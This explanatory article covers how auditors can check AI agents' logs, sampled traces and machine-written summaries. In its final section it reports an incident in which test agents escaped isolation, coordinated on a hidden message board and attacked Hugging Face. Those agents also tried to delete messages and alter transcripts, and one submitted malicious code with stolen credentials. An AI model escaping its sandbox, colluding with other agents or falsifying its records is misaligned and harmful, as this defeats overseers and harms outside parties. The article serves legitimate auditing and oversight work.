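| The gateway's log | The agent's log | Completeness | 100 unlogged emails |

With 300 random draws, each test has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of its 100 errors. Neither test can replace the other, because an unlogged email has no entry in the agent's log for the auditor to draw, and an invented email has no entry in the gateway's log. Even an auditor who traced all 10,000 entries in the agent's log to the gateway would still need the second test, which looks for deliveries without a match, to find the unlogged emails.

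If both logs give each email the same identifier, a program can match all the entries in both directions within seconds, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. Sampling helps when identifiers are missing, when a person has to read each item, or when the independent records are held by many outside parties, like the sellers' invoices in the invented month.

Some mismatches are harmless. For example, the agent may log an email just before midnight on 31 March and the gateway may date it 1 April, so the auditor should search slightly beyond the end of the month. Other mismatches, like the fourth email in state E, need more evidence.

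Neither test will detect an email that bypasses both logs. For example, the agent might open a webmail site in its browser and send a document from there. The auditor would have to check whether the firm's network blocks such routes.

### What a sample can say about "every"

As with payments, one unapproved email in a sample contradicts the firm's claim, but a clean sample cannot support a claim about every email.

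The firm could instead claim, before the draw, that at least 99% of the emails met P-7. The auditor would then draw 300 deliveries from the gateway's log and look for an earlier grant for each. If all 300 have one, the firm can make the weaker claim with 95% confidence. Drawing the 300 emails from the agent's log would not support the claim, because the agent could have left out the unapproved ones.

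Suppose 2 of the 300 deliveries have no grant, and the server has lost the relevant logs for 4 more. Under Zhao's rule, the two without grants contradict the original claim, and the four with lost logs are undecidable. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor would ordinarily count those four as deviations too. The rules are compatible because Zhao's verdict on a lost record concerns one email, while the PCAOB's rule limits what an auditor may conclude about all of them. The upper limit on the unapproved share is about 2% if the four had grants and about 4% if they did not, and the auditor should use the higher figure.

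A single percentage is also a crude measure of materiality, because the firm might tolerate 100 unapproved emails to its own lawyers but not even one to a newspaper. A program can list every delivery to an address the firm has never used, so the auditor can check all of those and sample the rest.

### Gaps in real agent logs

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

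Logs can have gaps even when nobody is hiding anything. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither it nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one triggered by invalid arguments, left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls had no effect, but an auditor looking for attempts at forbidden actions would miss them. Across all five harnesses in the experiments, 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

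Careful reading is a poor way to find such gaps. The researchers removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals, and a human panel flagged 37% and 10%.

Checking the harness's record against a second record worked much better. The researchers' sandbox kept its own ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the processes the harness ran. In one set of runs, comparing the ledger with the harness's record in both directions revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers had set the comparison rules before the runs. The results could be worse in live use, because the researchers controlled the whole sandbox and an auditor rarely controls the systems an agent uses.

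### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much a log contains. Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant actions that have any entry at all:

coverage = relevant actions with an entry / relevant actions that took place

Record Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that survive, among the actions that do have an entry.

Suppose the log for the invented month lists 950 of the 1,000 orders, and each entry should give the seller, amount, time, item and approval. If 600 entries have all five fields and 350 lack the item and the approval, then

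coverage = 950 / 1,000 = 95%

fidelity = (600 × 1 + 350 × 0.6) / 950 ≈ 85%

An auditor needs to know both coverage and fidelity. If an agent places 1,000 orders, a log that records only "the agent placed an order" for each one has full coverage but almost no fidelity, while a log with every detail of ten orders has full fidelity but 1% coverage. A high average can also hide a serious gap. Here fidelity is 85%, but the log doesn't show whether 350 of the recorded orders complied with a rule that requires approval.

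Coverage can't be calculated from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions took place. An auditor can estimate it with the second tracing test. If 285 of 300 randomly drawn sellers' invoices have an entry in the agent's log, coverage is about 95%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Nian and colleagues leave each operator to decide how much coverage is enough, and give no advice on setting the threshold.

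### Traces that nobody kept

Some logs are incomplete by design. Large online services can produce terabytes of traces a day, according to *Gleaner* (2026), which presents a design for choosing which traces to keep. *Sampling*, a guide from the open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry, describes two ways to choose.

With head sampling, the system decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, usually from the trace's ID number and a fixed rate such as 5%. OpenTelemetry never creates records for the parts of a trace that it doesn't select, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring company. With tail sampling, the system waits until all or most of a trace is complete before deciding, so it can keep every trace that contains an error.

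If the system keeps each trace with a known probability p, the auditor can count each surviving trace as 1/p traces. Any one trace then adds 1/p to the count with probability p, and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is

p × 1/p = 1

and the estimated total is right on average. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* describes how a monitoring system can calculate this weight from a threshold used in the sampling decision. At a rate of 1%, each surviving record counts as 100.

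Suppose every payment in the hypothetical month has its own trace and the system keeps a random 1% of the traces. If 12 of the roughly 10,000 traces kept show a payment to the wrong seller, the estimate for the month is 1,200 such payments, with a standard error of about 345.

Keeping only 1% of traces is as good as an auditor's own 1% sample for estimating a rate, but the auditor can't enlarge the sample later. Only about 10 of the 1,000 orders would have a trace, so the auditor couldn't check how the agent handled the rest. If an agent can choose its own trace IDs, it can choose ones that the system will drop, so another program should assign them.

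Tail sampling can distort rates badly. Suppose 10,000 of the month's 1,000,000 payments end in an error message, and the system keeps all of those traces and 1% of the rest:

| | Payments | Traces kept | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| No error | 990,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 990,000 |
| Share with an error | 1% | 50.3% | | 1% |

The weights correct the error rate only because the system keeps some ordinary traces. If it kept only errors and slow runs, fast, error-free payments would have a p of zero, and their weight, 1/p, would be undefined. A call that leaks data may finish quickly and without an error, so such a sample could omit every leak.

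Engineers have good reasons to prefer unusual traces. In one test system that *Gleaner* describes, 24.3% of the routes through the software produced 82.3% of the traces, so a random sample contains many near-duplicates. An operator can satisfy both engineers and auditors by keeping the unusual traces and a random sample of the rest. The operator should save the keep rate with each trace, because OpenTelemetry warns that an overloaded tail sampler may have to switch to a simpler method, which could change the rate.

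*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes keeping selected steps of a trace instead of keeping or discarding the whole trace. This could let an auditor cover more traces, but with a less complete record of each.

### What detailed logs cost

Storage space and delay are weak reasons to discard payment records. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested a logging system in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and found that each record of an action averaged 711 bytes. At that size, records for the invented month would take up about 711 megabytes. Writing a record usually took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Nian and colleagues tested a system that also checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs, and it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

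These records contain mostly hashes, labels and pointers, so the full messages need additional space. At about 500 bytes a record, a service with a million runs a day and a thousand records per run would produce half a terabyte of records daily. Screenshots are far larger, and a thousand of them can take hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. The operator can't retrieve the original screen later.

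More detailed records can reveal faults that standard monitoring traces miss. Shah and Kathrotia inserted faults into 120 runs, such as reusing an approval valid for only one action. Checks of the standard traces caught 23% of the faults and falsely flagged 35% of 120 normal runs, partly because the traces didn't record approvals. Checks of the detailed records caught 98% of the faults and flagged no normal runs. But Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so the result may not hold for faults they didn't anticipate.

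### European law and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Whether Article 12 covers an agent depends on its use, so an agent that only buys data may fall outside it. Zhao also points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

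Standards may fill in some of the detail. When Zhao checked in September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

Several Internet-Drafts go further, though none is binding. A working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, has a draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. The minimum fields for those records include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so an auditor couldn't check the firm's emails against P-7 with those fields alone.

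Sharif's proposed log format stores the details of a tool call only as a hash, so the log by itself doesn't show who received an email. An auditor who gets the recipient and the other details from the mail gateway can recompute the hash and compare it with the logged one. The draft lets agents at its lower trust levels write their own records and recommends an independent writer at the higher levels.

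*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes tying each authorization to the exact bytes of the request the agent sends, which would help meet Zhao's condition on arguments. Another draft, on the IETF's website, calls for evidence that exposes omissions and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the proposal closest to tracing in both directions. The user, the agent and the outside service would each keep records, linked by a shared identifier, and the service would record each request as it arrived instead of relying on the agent's account. An auditor could then start from either the agent's records or the service's. The draft expired on 19 November 2026 and offers no solution for a service that refuses to keep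 records or for operators who all collude.

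## Machine-written summaries of grouped conversations

A complete log can be too long to read. A language model can sort the records into groups with similar meanings and describe each group in a sentence or two. An auditor who receives only these descriptions is again relying on a summary record, but nobody can check this one by adding up the entries because it is prose.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed public account of such a system for AI usage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built Clio to learn how people used its chatbot without having staff read their conversations.

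### How Clio groups conversations

Clio starts by answering a set of questions about each conversation, and Anthropic calls the answers facets. A program computes some facets, such as the number of messages, and a small Claude model supplies the rest. One facet is a summary of what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names or other identifying details.

A second model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called a vector. Summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors indicates how alike the conversations are.

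An algorithm called k-means then divides the vectors into k groups. It starts with k center points, assigns every vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic chooses k, which can be in the thousands. It keeps the number secret because people could use it to work out how much coordinated misuse would escape notice.

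Next, a larger Claude model names and describes each group. It reads 50 random summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that the description distinguishes the group from its neighbors. The model also builds a hierarchy by proposing broader categories, merging near-duplicates and assigning each group to the best-fitting category. Analysts can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

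To protect privacy, Clio removes groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model also reads the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organization.

### How Anthropic tested it

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps by hand and then tested the system on synthetic conversations whose topics they knew:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary match the conversation? | 200 conversations | 96% did |
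| Does the title match the group? | 183 groups | 99% did for ordinary conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| Does each conversation belong in its group? | 5,904 assignments | An average of 3% per group did not |
| Does Clio recover ordinary topics? | 19,476 synthetic conversations | 94% accuracy |
| Does Clio recover harmful topics? | 19,488 synthetic conversations | 84% accuracy |

For the ordinary synthetic conversations, the researchers chose 20 topics and had Claude write the conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarized and grouped them without knowing the topics. The researchers then gave it the list and had it assign each group to a topic. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time. Clio scored lower on harmful topics, which the researchers attribute partly to Claude's evasiveness and partly to overlap between the topics.

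Someone auditing unknown activity wouldn't have the correct list of topics. When Clio had to generate its own categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Real conversations can also be messier than synthetic ones. In the manual review, the main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

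### Use and criticism through 2026

Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. In one large group, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorized employees trace results back to accounts.

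Anthropic has since applied the method to agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped similar actions from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. One group was titled "Autonomously execute cryptocurrency trades for profit generation", but Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades took place. It also had no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions. Claude estimated that 73% of the calls had some human involvement, which is an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. In another 2026 study, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent.

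An August 2026 note on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), renames the system Anthropic Insights. That month, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results.

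The results depended heavily on how the questions were worded, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withdrew all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the prompt was misphrased.

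The appendix also warns that descriptions can make behavior sound worse than it was. The naming prompt slightly favors titles that clearly describe harm, and a correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence". If an auditor asked "Which rule did this payment break?", the model might name 1,000,000 violations in a month without any, because the question assumes there was one. The question should allow the answer "none". Anthropic adds that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to topics, not to judgments about a model's behavior or a user's emotions.

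Clio's privacy protections have critics too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio. They argue that Anthropic's 2026 privacy audit, which found no violations, did not rule out such an attack.

### Similar text, different authority

Suppose an agent uses the same tool to buy two $2 files from the same data seller, one listing shop opening hours and the other home addresses. The purchases match on amount, tool and counterparty, but grouping by meaning can separate them if the log describes what the agent asked for. Grouping by meaning can also bring together purchases of home addresses from 40 different sellers. An auditor could use these groups as strata for sampling, but a bare payment voucher has no text to group.

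Similar descriptions of two actions are poor evidence that the agent had the same authority for both. Suppose an agent emails one contract to the firm's lawyer with a valid approval and another to a newspaper with no approval. Clio's summaries leave out names, so both might read "The agent emailed a contract to an outside recipient". The two emails would be in the same group, and the group's description would be accurate. A better text model wouldn't help, because the evidence of approval is in the authorization server's log. The auditor should first check that log for a valid approval of each email, and then group the emails that have none.

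Minimum group sizes can also remove the activity an auditor is looking for. Suppose 50 API calls in the invented month leaked customer data and the minimum size is 100. If the 50 calls form their own group, the system drops it. If they are in a group of 10,000 mostly ordinary lookups, there is a 78% chance that none of the leaks are among the 50 summaries the naming model reads. Even if one is, it may not affect a two-sentence description.

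Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behavior is absent. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but hide more rare events.

An auditor should at least ask how many records the system dropped. Anthropic gives an example with 100 conversations sorted by the user's frustration. If the results list 70% as low and 29% as medium, the one missing conversation must be rated high. With open-ended groups, subtraction shows how many records are missing but not what happened in them.

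### Testing a description in both directions

A reader with access to the underlying records can test the descriptions in both directions, much like tracing between two logs.

To test whether a description fits its group, the reader draws 30 members at random and judges each one. If all 30 fit, the reader can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the description fits at least about 90% of the group. With one misfit, that figure falls to about 85%. If all 30 must fit, a group with 3% misfits, Clio's average, would pass only about 40% of the time.

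The reader should check the description against the original records, since it can fit the summaries even if the summaries are wrong. It also helps to mix in 30 records from neighboring groups without marking which they are. A description such as "Handle business tasks" would fit nearly all 60 records, so it is too vague to be useful.

Testing 500 groups this way would take 15,000 checks, or 1,250 hours at five minutes each. Checking 300 records drawn from all the groups together would take 25 hours, but a clean result would support a claim only about the grouped records as a whole, since one small group could still have a completely wrong description.

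To test whether the descriptions leave anything out, the reader draws records from the whole population, including those the system dropped, and checks whether any published description covers what happened in each. If descriptions cover all 300 records in a sample, at most about 1% of the population lacks one. But the sample would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of the invented month's 50 leaks.

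A record can fail this test even if it belongs to a published group. Clio puts each conversation in only one group, and Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If an agent books a flight and then uploads the traveler's passport to an unknown website, the whole session might appear under "Book travel".

### Why group sizes need their own check

The size of a group can change even when the records don't. Suppose 300 records are at three points on a line, with 100 refunds at 0, 100 exchanges at 5 and 100 new orders at 10. If k-means has to make two groups, the result depends on where the centers start:

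| Starting centers | Final centers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0 and 7.5 | 100 refunds; 200 exchanges and new orders |
| 5 and 10 | 2.5 and 10 | 200 refunds and exchanges; 100 new orders |

Both results are stable because every record is already closest to its own group's center. Software usually picks the starting centers with a random seed, so changing the seed could double the size of the group that contains refunds.

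Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. For example, an agent's purchase of an address list may be grouped with other mailing lists if the model describes what the agent bought, but with debt collection if it describes why. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups. It recommends sorting records into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using open-ended groups to see what each category contains.

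An auditor can ask the operator to repeat the grouping with several seeds. This should be cheap because the summaries can be reused. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, of which $45 was for extracting facets such as the summaries. Grouping the conversations again, then naming and arranging the groups, would cost less than $4.

A size that stays the same across seeds can still be wrong. Suppose the group "Look up contact details" contains 20,000 of the month's 1,000,000 payments. A reader finds that 95% of its members fit the description, but so do 1% of the payments outside the group. The number of payments that fit is then

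0.95 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 980,000 = 28,800

The description fits nearly all of the group's members, but the group's reported size is about 30% too low. Correcting it requires a large sample of payments from outside the group. With a sample of 3,000, the estimate of 9,800 missing members would have a margin of error of about 3,500.

### How faithfully models summarize logs

Models also summarize individual logs, as the analysis agents did in the investigation described in the next section. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built when Claude became able to operate a computer. A model summarizes each interaction, then writes a report from hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user. The report can expose a click farm, where each click on its own looks like ordinary website testing.

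Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm and 98% complete enough, though both ratings allowed minor faults. At the same accuracy, about 200 of the hypothetical month's 5,000 sessions would have a summary with a serious error.

The reports on users were harder to test. When a report suggested a violation, a reviewer read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations. But this procedure tests only alarming reports, so an auditor should also read a random sample of sessions from users whose reports look harmless.

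Agents' summaries of their own work raise a different problem. An agent on a long task can run out of space in its context window, so it writes a handoff summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* examines statements in these summaries about what the agent may do next. In one of its examples, a tool rejects a request, and the summary records the rejection as a rule that such requests need approval.

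*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% to 2.4% of readable summaries and unsupported permissions in 0.1% to 1.3%. Two AI readers confirmed each case, but they read only summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. If every session in the hypothetical month had one handoff, these rates would put an unsupported permission in between 5 and 65 sessions. An auditor who relied on the summaries could mistake those permissions for real approvals.

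The paper also cites an OpenAI report that some summaries from training runs contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading reduced the rate in later runs.

A fixed format may make summaries more reliable. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) argues that a structured, step-by-step report is more faithful and complete than one a model writes freely, when judged against human annotations. For payments, a program could copy the seller, amount and approval number from the log, and the model would describe only the purpose. The auditor could then check the approval number against the authorization server without relying on the model's wording.

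## Reviewing 1,300 agent transcripts after the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, three researchers had to work out what about 1,200 AI agents had done over several days. The agents' transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the researchers used keyword searches to find the relevant ones, checked a random sample for gaps, and had AI models do most of the reading.

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR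 and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. The three researchers took no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript.

### Counting messages instead of entries

OpenAI's copy of the message board contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents had started their messages with the same two letters, which narrowed the list to 1,200,597 entries. Most of these weren't messages either, because agents had to split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries.

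| Type of entry | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of 5,855 files | 1,048,169 | 87.3% |
| Messages | 70,677 | 5.9% |
| Unsorted | 81,751 | 6.8% |
| All | 1,200,597 | 100% |

The number of messages here is the sum of five categories in the report. The report's text gives a lower figure of about 63,000, but says the unsorted entries probably include a few thousand more. Either count is consistent with the headline figure of over 70,000 messages and files.

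The sampling unit matters a lot here because a random sample of 100 entries would contain about 87 pieces of files and only six messages. To estimate how often agents shared files, the investigators weighted each piece by one divided by the number of pieces in its file, so that each file counted once.

They also worked with an OpenAI researcher to check a sample of the 18.8 million entries without the two letters, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. The report describes the sample as random but says a language model selected it. A language model is a poor source of randomness unless it runs a program to draw the sample.

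The copy may not exactly match what the agents wrote. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the server. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

### Choosing transcripts by keyword

For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. For the third visit, it searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the address of the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, of which 1,074 came from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

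The first set was useful for describing how agents carried out the attack, but not for estimating how many took part. OpenAI had picked those transcripts partly because they showed signs of the attack, so the share of attackers among them would be higher than the share among all agents. Agents that heard about the attack and ignored it were less likely to be in the set. An auditor of the invented month would have the same problem if they pulled only the sessions with a suspicious payment.

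The later set does allow an estimate, because the search selected agents for contact with the board, regardless of what they did next. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack. The share rises to over 90% if we count only the 533 agents that the report treats as active on the board at the time of the attack.

Neither percentage covers the tens of thousands of other agents that OpenAI launched for the test. The search left out every agent that never came across the board, so it can't show how likely an agent was to find the board or how many agents cheated on their own.

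A search for one address is also easier to describe and repeat than a search for signs of wrongdoing, which requires someone to guess how wrongdoing will appear in a transcript. But it misses any agent that used only another channel, or whose transcript no longer includes the part that mentions the board.

The extra transcripts changed some of the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They also found that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries.

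### Tracing messages to the transcripts

To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. This is half of the two-direction test from the section on complete logs, with the board as the second record.

They first tried it on the second visit. Of 100 random messages, 15 were about the Hugging Face attack, and an analysis agent found the writers of only 3 of those 15 in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and found 6. It then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced only 25% of them to the transcripts, even though the transcripts had been chosen for signs of the intrusion.

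On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 messages, this time to test the full set of 1,300 transcripts. An analysis agent found both the writer and the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases. In another six it found the writer but not the action, and in one case it found neither. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the exact binomial method:

| Transcripts | What the search found | Count | Share | 95% interval |
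|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 285 | Writer of an attack message, first search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| First 285 | Writer of an attack message, OpenAI's search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| First 285 | Writer of an attack message, larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| All 1,300 | Writer and action, any message | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| All 1,300 | At least the writer, any message | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to almost 100% |

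Wijk and colleagues' appendix breaks down the six partial matches by cause, but its rows add up to seven, so one count must be off by one. In three cases the agent posted the message after its transcript ended. In two, the system had reset the agent's workspace and erased the recent part of its transcript.

The investigators conclude that agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. This sample doesn't quite support that, because the lower end of the interval is 94.6%. If they had drawn 300 messages and failed to trace three, the lower end would have been about 97%. They also say that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. That estimate is close to the 93% in the sample but could be several points too high.

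A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The investigators lowered the estimate to 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers can't check the adjustment.

The keyword search covered only ExploitGym transcripts, so it couldn't show whether agents on other tasks had used the board. The tracing test also fills this gap, because if many of those agents had used the board, more than one message in 100 would have gone untraced.

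The test is weaker for agents that posted little. Suppose the set lacked 60 agents that each posted one message. They would be about 5% of the agents but account for less than 0.1% of the messages, and a sample of 100 messages would have only about an 8% chance of including one of theirs. An agent that read the board but never posted couldn't appear in the sample.

The result also depends on the analysis agent's judgment. In the first test, it missed at least three writers whose transcripts it had. A wrong match would instead make the set look more complete than it is. People could check the 93 exact matches fairly quickly, since each points to a particular action in a particular transcript.

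### Nine agents out of thirty

One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments on the board, and other agents passed some of them on. The investigators drew 30 transcripts at random and found that 9 of the agents had received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big].

The estimate is therefore 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49%, or about 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents. The sample shows that the coordinator reached far more than a few followers, but it is too small to determine whether the coordinator reached a sixth of the agents or nearly half. An estimate within five percentage points would have required about 250 transcripts.

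The 30% also doesn't measure control, because an agent may ignore an assignment, or carry it out but spend most of its time on something else. The investigators roughly estimated that the coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, often as an agent that directed other agents. The investigators had it search every part of every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. It listed the most relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5. Other analysis agents then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports.

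These reports came to well over a thousand pages. People could only spot-check them, and even that was hard, because a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without the pages around it. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

Some of the errors they caught were simple. An analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

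The most troubling error was that the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it said the first account might have made the behavior sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved the behavior. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

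This is a nonsampling error, so having the same model read more transcripts wouldn't remove it. A second opinion from the same model is also weak evidence, as the malicious code shows.

Another reason GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice of reviewer is that copies of it had taken part in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An auditor could reduce this risk by having a model from another developer read a random sample of the same transcripts.

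Several of the report's numbers also depend heavily on definitions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. The model also built a database of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, far more than the board contained. Wijk and colleagues think the database counted some messages twice and included many that agents tried and failed to post. Several of their charts use this database, so the charts are better evidence of how the agents' interests shifted than of how many messages the agents sent.

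The search for agents that tried to warn a human found between three and six examples, and in all of them the agent briefly considered warning a human but did nothing. The count does not show how many other examples the model overlooked.

The investigators could test some of the model's work more thoroughly. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the analysis agents estimated the times from moments when an agent saw the time. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with the estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

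This test also has a sampling problem, because known times tend to cluster and the hidden ones usually had another known time close by. Where there were few known times, the estimates could be off by hours, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of those times.

### Why they used the model anyway

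The investigators believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had enough time. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a token is about three quarters of a word. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them.

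By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough for a model to get through that much text in a few minutes. They say a similar investigation would otherwise have been infeasible in the time available. Still, they are less confident in their account of this incident than in their accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

The investigators read some random excerpts. With more time, people could have labeled enough of these to measure the model's errors and correct its counts, as described in the section on AI screens.

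### OpenAI's report and the critics

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. According to The Indian Express, the 38-page report covers the incident's full two months, but in less depth than the 91-page outside investigation. That investigation concentrated on a single week.

Some of the most important facts about OpenAI's response concern events outside that week. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at OpenAI had noticed by late May that models were reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The outside investigators couldn't assess any of this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the quality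 of OpenAI's investigation.

OpenAI's report gives the more complete timeline, and the outside report is the better source on how the agents reasoned and worked together. Where the two reports match, they aren't fully independent evidence, because OpenAI drew on the outside findings. The outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says it worked with other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding.

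The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In July, the usual account was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had already revised its July statement in other ways. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are acceptable as long as the company discloses and dates them.

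Critics have objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the investigation. OpenAI set the dates, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. In OpenAI's favor, it twice invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

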